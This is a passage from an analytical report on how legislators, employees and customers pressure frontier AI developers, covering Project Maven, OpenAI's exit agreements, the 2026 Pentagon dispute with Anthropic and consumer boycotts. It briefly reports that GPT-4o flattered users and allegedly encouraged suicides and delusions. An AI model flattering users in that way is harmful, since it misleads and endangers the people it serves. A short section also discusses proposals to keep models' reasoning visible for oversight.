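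The episode shows legislators the risk of bargaining with one company at a time. Wiener weakened his bill and got a lukewarm endorsement from one major developer, but the others still opposed it.

### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 but left many details of its rules for general-purpose models to a code of practice. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that these workshops gave developers privileged access.

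The final code appeared in July 2025, more than two months late. Developers of the most capable models must write a safety framework, define unacceptable risks, test their models and report serious incidents to the Commission. Many of these duties resemble commitments already in the companies' own policies. The code sometimes goes further, for example by requiring independent evaluators in many cases.

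Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying it went beyond the AI Act. Refusing had limited value, because the Act applies to Meta anyway. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

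### How companies shape the agenda

Deciding what the debate is about may matter more than lobbying over particular clauses. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 about how companies influence American policy. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy such as private meetings in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and donations in only four.

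Agenda-setting includes both claims that regulation would help China win an AI race and companies' safety policies. Some experts worried that Anthropic's policy and the White House commitments in effect set the agenda for regulation, because officials with little technical expertise would start from what companies were already doing. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know more than anyone else. Another expert noted that the prospect of future jobs can influence officials, because the people who write the first AI rules will have contacts that make companies want to hire them.

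The interviewers showed the experts a list of possible methods, which may have affected their answers. The counts measure what experts noticed, not what changed policy. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about large developers using strict rules to keep out competitors.

Public attention may explain why this influence works better on some issues than on others. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2010) studied rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan and concluded that business loses power over an issue as the public comes to care about it. He calls the politics of neglected issues "quiet politics". Politicians defer to companies' expertise when they think voters aren't paying attention, and press coverage can end that deference.

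The defeat of SB 1047 is consistent with this argument. The bill attracted a lot of publicity for technology legislation but had little salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they vote. In 2024, few politicians expected to lose an election over AI safety. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, adds that public attention can divide companies. Once it was clear that the British government would impose tough reforms on large banks after the financial crisis, each bank concentrated on its own problems instead of their common interests. If AI becomes an issue that decides elections, developers' policy staff should lose some of their influence over the main decisions, but they would probably keep it over details that few voters follow, such as how often a company must test a model.

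### What congressional aides think voters want

Public opinion can also fail to reach politicians. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018) surveyed 101 senior congressional aides in August 2016. They asked each aide what share of the politician's constituents supported each of five policies, then compared the answers with estimates from large opinion polls.

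The aides were often badly wrong, usually in a conservative direction. Of those surveyed, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon emissions. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing Barack Obama's health care law, and nearly every Republican aide overestimated it. Aides whose bosses faced close elections were generally no more accurate.

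Aides who had more contact with business and conservative groups than with liberal and citizens' groups made larger errors. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with an experiment in the same survey, in which aides took letters from businesses as more representative of their constituents than letters from ordinary people. In another experiment, which kept individual aides' answers hidden, about 45% appeared to have changed their minds about legislation after a group donated to their boss.

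Only 9.6% of the invited aides took part, and with 101 respondents the 45% figure is imprecise. None of the five policies concerned AI. Congress had considered bills on all five within about a year, so aides had heard a great deal about them, yet they still misjudged public opinion. They may well do worse on AI, where most of them have less experience and developers employ many of the experts. A campaign with public opinion on its side should therefore show each office figures for its own district.

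### Detailed rules that companies can drop

The case for working through policy staff is that they produce most of the detail. They can specify which test should count as a warning and who should see the result, which protesters demanding safe AI can't easily do. Their rules became a basis for Californian and European regulations, as METR had hoped when it described voluntary policies as practice for regulation.

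The argument against relying on companies' own policies is that a company's staff write rules the company is willing to follow, and the company can change them if it becomes unwilling. Legislators who start from those rules may also write weaker laws than they otherwise would have. This is hard to test, because without the companies' policies legislators might have written stricter laws or none at all.

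Both arguments are partly right, and how easily a company can drop a rule depends on who else is involved.

| Rule | What a developer must do to drop or change it |
|---|---|
| White House and Seoul commitments | Nothing formal |
| Anthropic's own policy | Get its board's approval |
| Safety framework under California's 2025 law | Publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days |
| EU code of practice | Show the Commission that it complies with the AI Act in another way |

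Even the Californian law lets a company rewrite its own framework, though it must do so publicly. People who negotiate with policy staff might get more from a clause that requires an outsider's consent, or at least public notice, before the company can weaken a rule. They tend to concentrate instead on how strict the rule is.

Policy staff are nevertheless unlikely to bring about a long pause, since Anthropic's executives dropped even a conditional promise of one when they thought rivals would not match it. METR said from early on that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It revised that passage in October 2023, a month after publication, because readers worried that people would mistake such commitments for a good substitute for regulation.

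## Employees

AI developers depend on the researchers and engineers who build their models. These employees can put pressure on a company by leaving, refusing particular work, or telling outsiders what is happening there. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield argued that AI workers have unusual bargaining power because few people have their skills and companies compete hard to hire them. That competition later intensified. In June 2025, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

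Employees also carry outside opinions into the company. They read critics' essays, have friends at nonprofits and argue about those opinions at work, so a campaigner who convinces a few respected researchers gains advocates whom executives see every day. The podcast host Rob Wiblin attributes much of employees' influence to fear. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he argues that companies are scared their staff will decide they work for the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent.

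### Google leaves Project Maven

Google joined Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-video program, in 2017, and the technology site Gizmodo made its role public in March 2018. In April, thousands of employees signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be in the business of war. They wanted him to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, eventually signed.

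About a dozen Google employees resigned. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in the cloud division had refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win sensitive government contracts, and that management postponed the feature.

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles under which Google would not build weapons, or surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It would keep working with the military in areas like cybersecurity, training and veterans' health care. The signatories had wanted a complete ban.

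Project Maven is still good evidence that employees can change a company's conduct. Two months after employees protested in a letter, Google decided not to renew the contract, and no accident or rival's withdrawal explains the decision. Internal emails obtained by The Intercept show that Google had expected the work to grow to as much as $250 million a year. But it gave up little at the time, because the contract was initially worth only about $9 million and Google's annual revenue was above $100 billion.

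In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the required security certifications, so it may not have given up much. Project Maven continued with other contractors, including Palantir.

Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) surveyed 160 American AI professionals for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and found that most were positive or neutral about working on Pentagon-funded projects. This suggests that a determined minority of employees was apparently enough to influence developers' strategy.

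### The weapons pledge disappears

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its pledges on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, six years and eight months after making them. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change by arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together.

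By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had opened their models to defence work, so Google was turning down business its rivals were accepting. Its employees had also lost some of their leverage. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in 2023. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The following month about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter against military contracts, and Time reported in August that they had received no meaningful response. Some employees complained internally when Google dropped the pledges, but there was no revolt like the one in 2018.

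Google's AI principles covered all future contracts, whereas its decision on Maven covered only one. But Google could rewrite the principles without anyone's consent. Employees who win such a promise may have to defend it years later, when many of the people who fought for it have left.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was making departing employees either sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

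Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he hadn't known about the threat to do so, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and had his signature. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI began releasing former employees from the promise and said it would not cancel their shares.

OpenAI conceded quickly because the change was easy to make and the threat to morale was serious. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its work on controlling very capable AI, had just resigned, and Leike had complained publicly that safety was losing out to "shiny products". The concession made later pressure possible because former employees could now criticise OpenAI without risking their savings. Some of them signed the 2025 letter against its restructuring.

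On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements prevent them from speaking to anyone else. They wanted companies to:

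- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body
- support a culture of open criticism
- not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI later published its internal policy on raising concerns, but no frontier developer is known to have accepted the demand about publishing confidential information. California's 2025 law for frontier developers bans retaliation against some staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain colleagues, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. The law mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage those risks, and it doesn't protect employees who give confidential information to a newspaper.

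### "Pacing the Frontier"

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to stop or slow down, and said competition prevents companies and countries from doing so alone.

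akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the list on 28 July. Of the 1,134 signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Almost a quarter were anonymous. The signatories who gave their names included Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory, Shengjia Zhao. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

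Unlike the Maven letter, which was a protest against management, *Pacing the Frontier* had management's support at two of the largest developers. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, Axios reported. OpenAI agreed that developers might need to pace AI, Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement", and Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*).

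The request drew such broad support partly because it was vague. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panic. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. His colleague Leo Gao thought humanity's survival depended on slowing the race.

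The letter had little discernible effect on anyone's conduct. The training pauses in August followed accidents, and METR later found Anthropic's progress speeding up. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September. In November, OpenAI took a small step by proposing its newly published perplexity figures as a pacing measure, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, had asked for something like this when he signed the letter. He wanted companies to start designing pacing mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

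Schulman also thought the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary, and this may be its main effect. An executive risks less by talking about slowing down after hundreds of his own staff and his rivals' chief scientists have signed the same request. But Altman was already talking about pacing that week, so the statement may have reflected a change of mind among executives as much as it caused one.

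### Jacob Coxon resigns

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, was one of the Anthropic employees who signed. He resigned in early September and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post had more than 115 million views by 9 September.

Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving, which made him more credible. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and no longer had anything to gain from Anthropic's valuation. He still owned OpenAI shares. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that in November he pledged to donate his equity.

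Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, confirmed much of the warning. He replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

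Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon called for coordination between companies and suggested that even a temporary pause in improving capabilities might be necessary. Amodei's essay proposing coordination appeared a few days later. Coxon's resignation may have affected the essay's timing, but Anthropic had taken a similar position in June. Both men may also have been reacting to METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which Coxon described as a shock and Amodei cited.

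### Three researchers lose their jobs

In the summer of 2026, employees at OpenAI took up an idea from Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers read these steps to see what a model is doing. Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies avoid new designs that would hide more of this reasoning. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher, posted a link to the proposal in an internal channel that included Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

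On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI began investigating a leak, and on 1 October it fired Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Balesni and Korbak had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt, who denies being the source of the leak. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and Korbak's job included working with METR. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. In April 2024 it had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak,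 and he disputed the allegation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from speaking up. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three researchers said they feared the company's statements about their departure had chilled open disagreement about safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. OpenAI's research leaders still say they agree that keeping models' reasoning visible requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, but so far they have only said so.

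The internal debate continued after the firings. In November, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted their companies to stop training new models altogether, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, which summarises an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to its next large training run. Staff concern may have contributed to that decision, but neither company has said so.

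### When management concedes and when it retaliates

Campaigns by gay and lesbian employees at large American companies have a longer record. From the early 1990s, many of these employees asked their employers to extend health insurance to same-sex partners. In *Changing Corporate America from Inside Out* (2004), Nicole Raeburn traced many of the early successes to employee networks. In *The Nixon-in-China Effect* (2008), Forrest Briscoe and Sean Safford tracked how this benefit spread through the Fortune 500 between 1990 and 2005. Companies were more likely to copy it after firms known for resisting activists had adopted it, while adoption by firms that often gave in had less influence.

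If AI developers behave similarly, a safety concession from Meta would do more to move the industry than the same concession from Anthropic.

Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick (2014) found that employees were more likely to form LGBT groups at companies with more liberal chief executives. Employees make more requests when they expect a sympathetic response, so the success rate of past petitions probably overstates what they could get from a hostile chief executive. Insuring same-sex partners also cost companies little compared with delaying an AI model.

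Employees who disclose wrongdoing often suffer for it. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees exposed 17% of them. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under duress or having their duties significantly changed. Union organisers face similar risks. Kate Bronfenbrenner (2009) studied a random sample of American union election campaigns from 1999 to 2003 and found that employers dismissed workers in 34% of them, although much of her evidence came from the unions.

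Neither study is about petitions. Managers have stronger reasons to retaliate against employees who report fraud or organise a union than against those who sign a petition, because fraud can send managers to prison and a union permanently reduces their control. But Google's record shows a similar pattern. It gave way when thousands of employees signed a petition against Maven, and fired a much smaller group that occupied offices over Nimbus. A company can also both concede and retaliate. In November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees walked out over its handling of sexual harassment, and within a week it stopped requiring staff to take harassment claims to private arbitration. Two of the organisers later accused managers of retaliating against them, which Google denied.

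### Shares, replacements and staff who want speed

Most employees of a frontier developer own part of it, so a slowdown could cost them money. OpenAI's staff had a lucrative share sale at stake when they helped to restore Altman in 2023. Unvested shares also give employees a reason to stay quiet. Once employees can sell, the effect may reverse, because a researcher who is already rich can afford to resign. Anthropic's stock market debut in November may therefore lead to more people like Coxon, or at least more early retirements.

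AI could also make employees easier to replace. Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, according to Axios. If models take over most research too, threats to resign will matter less, except from the few people whose judgement the company still needs. So staff who want to slow AI down may have more influence now than in two years.

Resigning can also worsen the race between AI developers. Several of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, and then built one of its strongest rivals. When cautious people leave a developer or refuse to join it, the remaining staff are less likely to object to later decisions.

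Some employees want to move faster. Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot he had helped build, and he co-founded a company that released its own. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license that company's technology and rehire him. Executives who remember this will worry about losing researchers who want to move faster, as well as those who want more caution.

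The sociologist Isabelle Ferreras thinks protecting whistleblowers is not enough and that employees need formal power. Her paper *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025) proposes a second chamber alongside the board, elected by staff, that would help choose top management and could veto major strategic decisions. Some German companies have a weaker arrangement, in which workers elect a third of the supervisory board. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compares companies incorporated just before and just after a 1994 reform that ended this requirement for new companies. Companies that kept worker directors paid about the same wages as those without them and invested more in capital. A staff chamber at an AI developer might likewise vote for more computing power, especially if its voters owned shares.

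## Customers: users, businesses and the military

Customers can pressure a developer more easily than its employees can, because they only have to stop paying. Switching to a rival hurts the developer more than just cancelling, because the rival gains their business. Buyers large enough to negotiate can also write limits or guarantees into their contracts. Other customers can complain publicly, which may deter potential buyers.

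### Who pays the developers

Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. Customers who pay by usage provided about $3.8 billion of its $4.6 billion revenue in 2025, and subscriptions provided $789 million, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Companies buy some of the subscriptions, so individual consumers probably provided less than a sixth of the total.

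| Source of Anthropic's revenue (categories overlap) | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Customers paying by use, mostly businesses | 2025 | 83% |
| Subscriptions, by consumers and some businesses | 2025 | 17% |
| Two largest customers | 2025 | 24% |
| Five largest customers | January to September 2026 | about 25% |
| Sales through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft | First half of 2026 | 48% |

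The 2026 figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Anthropic's revenue for those nine months was $33.24 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, so the five largest customers paid an average of about $1.7 billion each. More than nine million people would each have to pay $20 a month over the same period to match that average.

Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut or cancel their spending at any time, as Muppidi and Hirsch (2026) point out in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*. Few seem to be leaving, and by September 2026 existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Leaving may also be hard. In a survey of 500 American executives by the software company Zapier, 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier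 shut off its service, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Zapier has an interest in this finding because it sells tools that connect different suppliers' software.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are in a stronger position than ordinary customers. They bill customers who buy Claude through their marketplaces, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic's prospectus calls the cloud providers "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they could favour their own models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

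OpenAI depends more on consumers than Anthropic does. It said in late 2024 that most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*. By March 2026, it said businesses provided more than 40% of its revenue. A consumer boycott should therefore hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic, though less than it would have two years ago.

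AI developers' rules on training data show that businesses have more bargaining power than consumers. In March 2023, after software developers complained, OpenAI stopped training its models on data sent through its programming interface unless the customer agreed. That rule still applies, while consumers have to opt out. Anthropic, which had not previously trained on consumers' chats by default, began doing so in autumn 2025 unless they objected, but exempted its business customers. Businesses would be unlikely to send a developer their confidential documents on any other terms.

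### OpenAI brings back GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT the same day. Many users were attached to GPT-4o's warm, chatty manner, and some considered it a friend or partner. They complained on Reddit and X and threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within about a day Sam Altman said that paying users could have it back, and it was back in their menus by the following week. He admitted that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, and promised plenty of notice if it ever withdrew the model.

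Users almost certainly caused this reversal. OpenAI had carried out its plan and then undid part of it within days, and no accident or rival's move explains why. The change was also cheap, because keeping an old model running for a minority of users cost far less than losing subscribers during the launch of its new flagship.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The figure was low partly because OpenAI didn't let free users choose GPT-4o and made paying users select it from a menu. Even 0.1% was probably several hundred thousand people. Users had won six more months of access through an earlier protest. They protested again, with petitions and threats to cancel, but this time OpenAI didn't give way.

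Users may have had a more lasting effect on OpenAI's newer models. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer within weeks of its release and said that feedback about GPT-4o had influenced the personality of later versions.

Satisfying these users did not make ChatGPT safer. GPT-4o was known for flattering people and agreeing with them, and in April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made this worse. Seven lawsuits filed in California in November 2025 alleged that the model had encouraged suicides and delusions. Customers push developers to provide what they like, and these users liked the agreeableness that most worried critics.

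### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. The military came to use Claude on classified systems, reportedly including during the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

The two sides then disagreed about limits. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either, but that the law, not a supplier, should determine what the military may do. Dario Amodei replied that the law had not caught up with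 AI. For example, the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without human involvement, but he did not rule out autonomous weapons in the future.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. He threatened to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label normally meant for companies linked to foreign adversaries, or to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to serve national defence. Amodei refused on 26 February. He noted that the threats contradicted each other, because Hegseth was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

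The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. On 3 March Hegseth barred Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

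Losing the contract alone would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million, about 0.6% of its revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The supply chain designation was a much larger threat because it let the Pentagon, unlike an ordinary customer, take away other customers' spending as well as its own. It stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and many of them are large companies with other uses for it.

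### OpenAI signs, then amends its contract

OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks on the evening of 27 February, hours after Trump's order. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful" standard. Altman had told his staff that he shared Anthropic's limits, and he said OpenAI's contract protected them. But the text he published allowed use for all lawful purposes and mostly restated existing laws and policies, which was the position Anthropic had rejected.

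Many consumers sided with Anthropic. On Saturday 28 February, nearly four times as many American users uninstalled ChatGPT's mobile app as on the day before, the research company Sensor Tower estimated. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. A boycott campaign called QuitGPT soon claimed 1.5 million participants, although its count included people who had only shared its message.

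Before the deal, hundreds of Google employees and dozens of OpenAI employees had also objected in an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, which asked their leaders to refuse the same uses that Anthropic had refused. Unlike the Project Maven petition, the letter supported a rival company against the government.

On 2 March, Altman said that OpenAI had been wrong to rush and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI and the Pentagon added new terms.

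| Issue | What Anthropic wanted | OpenAI's first published terms | OpenAI's amended terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | Existing law applies | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons for now | Human control where law or policy requires it | Unchanged |
| Agencies such as the NSA | Foreign intelligence work allowed | No specific exclusion | Excluded unless the contract changes |

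The amendment came three days after the pressure and changed a contract that OpenAI had already announced, so outsiders and staff very likely caused it. It is hard to say which mattered more. Lawyers and journalists had also criticised the wording, and Altman may have cared more about his own researchers' opinion than about uninstalled apps. The users' financial threat was modest. Most of the 1.5 million people in the boycott probably weren't paying anything, but even if all of them had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled for six months, OpenAI would have lost $180 million, slightly less than the $200 million ceiling on a 2025 Pentagon contract.

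OpenAI also gave up very little. It kept the contract, and the Pentagon said it had not intended to spy on Americans anyway. The word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that happens as a by-product, and outsiders can't check what the military does on classified systems. The new terms bind the Pentagon on paper, but whether they changed anyone's conduct is unknown. They did not satisfy Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team and resigned on 7 March, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation.

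### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as an unconstitutional attempt to punish the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government only had to win once to create risks for everyone who relies on Anthropic's models.

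The courts were interpreting different laws. Both accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive, but the appeals court held that the second law didn't require one. According to the ruling, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The government had shown that Claude refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that the model might refuse to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

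By that reasoning, the military could consider a model unreliable because of almost any safeguard its developer trains into it. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

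For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but the September ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government. In June the administration imposed an export control on Anthropic's most capable models, and the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it. Hegseth used the occasion to celebrate having thrown Anthropic out. Yet the company signed the White House Accord with Trump four days after losing in the appeals court, but the two sides have not announced a settlement over military use.

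Anthropic estimates that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but no court has confirmed that figure. Its revenue still rose by 47% between the second and third quarters, so it could evidently afford to refuse. A smaller developer, or one that depended on defence contracts, might not have been able to. The exclusion also caused difficulty for the Pentagon, since Claude seems to have been hard to replace quickly. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models by mid-June, more than three months after the break.

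The dispute will probably make other developers more careful about refusing the government. Anthropic told investors that the government's actions and attitudes towards it could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Refusing won the company admirers among consumers, but consumers provide a small part of its income. OpenAI, which sells more to consumers, made a small concession to them but still accepted the contract that had angered them. In both cases, consumers did not get the Pentagon to accept the limits Anthropic wanted on weapons.

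### How much boycotts and protests cost

Researchers have measured the effects of boycotts and protests on companies outside AI. In *Social Movements as Extra-Institutional Entrepreneurs*, King and Soule (2007) studied 342 protests against American companies that the New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. They compared each company's share price around the protest with the price expected from movements in the rest of the market, and found falls of roughly 0.4% to 1%. Share prices fell more when protests concerned workers or consumers and when they got more coverage. They fell less for companies that had already been in the news a lot, presumably because investors learned less from the protest.

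A fall of 1% costs the shareholders of a trillion-dollar company $10 billion, but that is small next to ordinary movements in technology shares. Anthropic's rose 17% on their first day of trading. AI developers are also constantly in the news, so on this evidence a protest should affect them less than it would most companies. The study includes only protests that a national newspaper reported, so the average protest probably has a smaller effect.

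Boycotted companies make concessions more often than these figures might suggest. King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, examined 144 boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that roughly a third of the targets conceded at least something. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott attracted heavy press coverage and when their sales or reputation had already been declining. The number of people who stopped buying was hard to observe and may not have mattered much, because boycotts seem to work mainly by threatening a company's public image.

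These results, like the first study's, leave out boycotts that no newspaper noticed, most of which presumably failed. Campaigners may also choose targets that look ready to give in. The count also doesn't measure how much companies gave up, since it treats changing a supplier and abandoning a main product alike as concessions.

OpenAI's amendment fits King's findings reasonably well. The press covered the boycott heavily, and OpenAI's reputation for safety had been suffering since the 2024 resignations. But its sales were growing fast, and one case isn't enough to test a statistical pattern.

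Companies also respond to boycotts by trying to improve their image. In *Keeping Up Appearances* (2013), McDonnell and King counted press releases about good works, such as donations and environmental programmes, from the targets of 221 boycotts announced between 1990 and 2005. The companies issued significantly more of them after a boycott was announced. The increase was larger when the boycott got more attention, when the company had a better reputation to protect, and when it had often made such claims before.

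Frontier developers with a reputation for safety are likely to respond in the same way, by publishing more about safety when customers get angry. The study doesn't show that such claims replace real changes, because a company can do both. But campaigners should expect more reassuring announcements whether or not their campaign is working.

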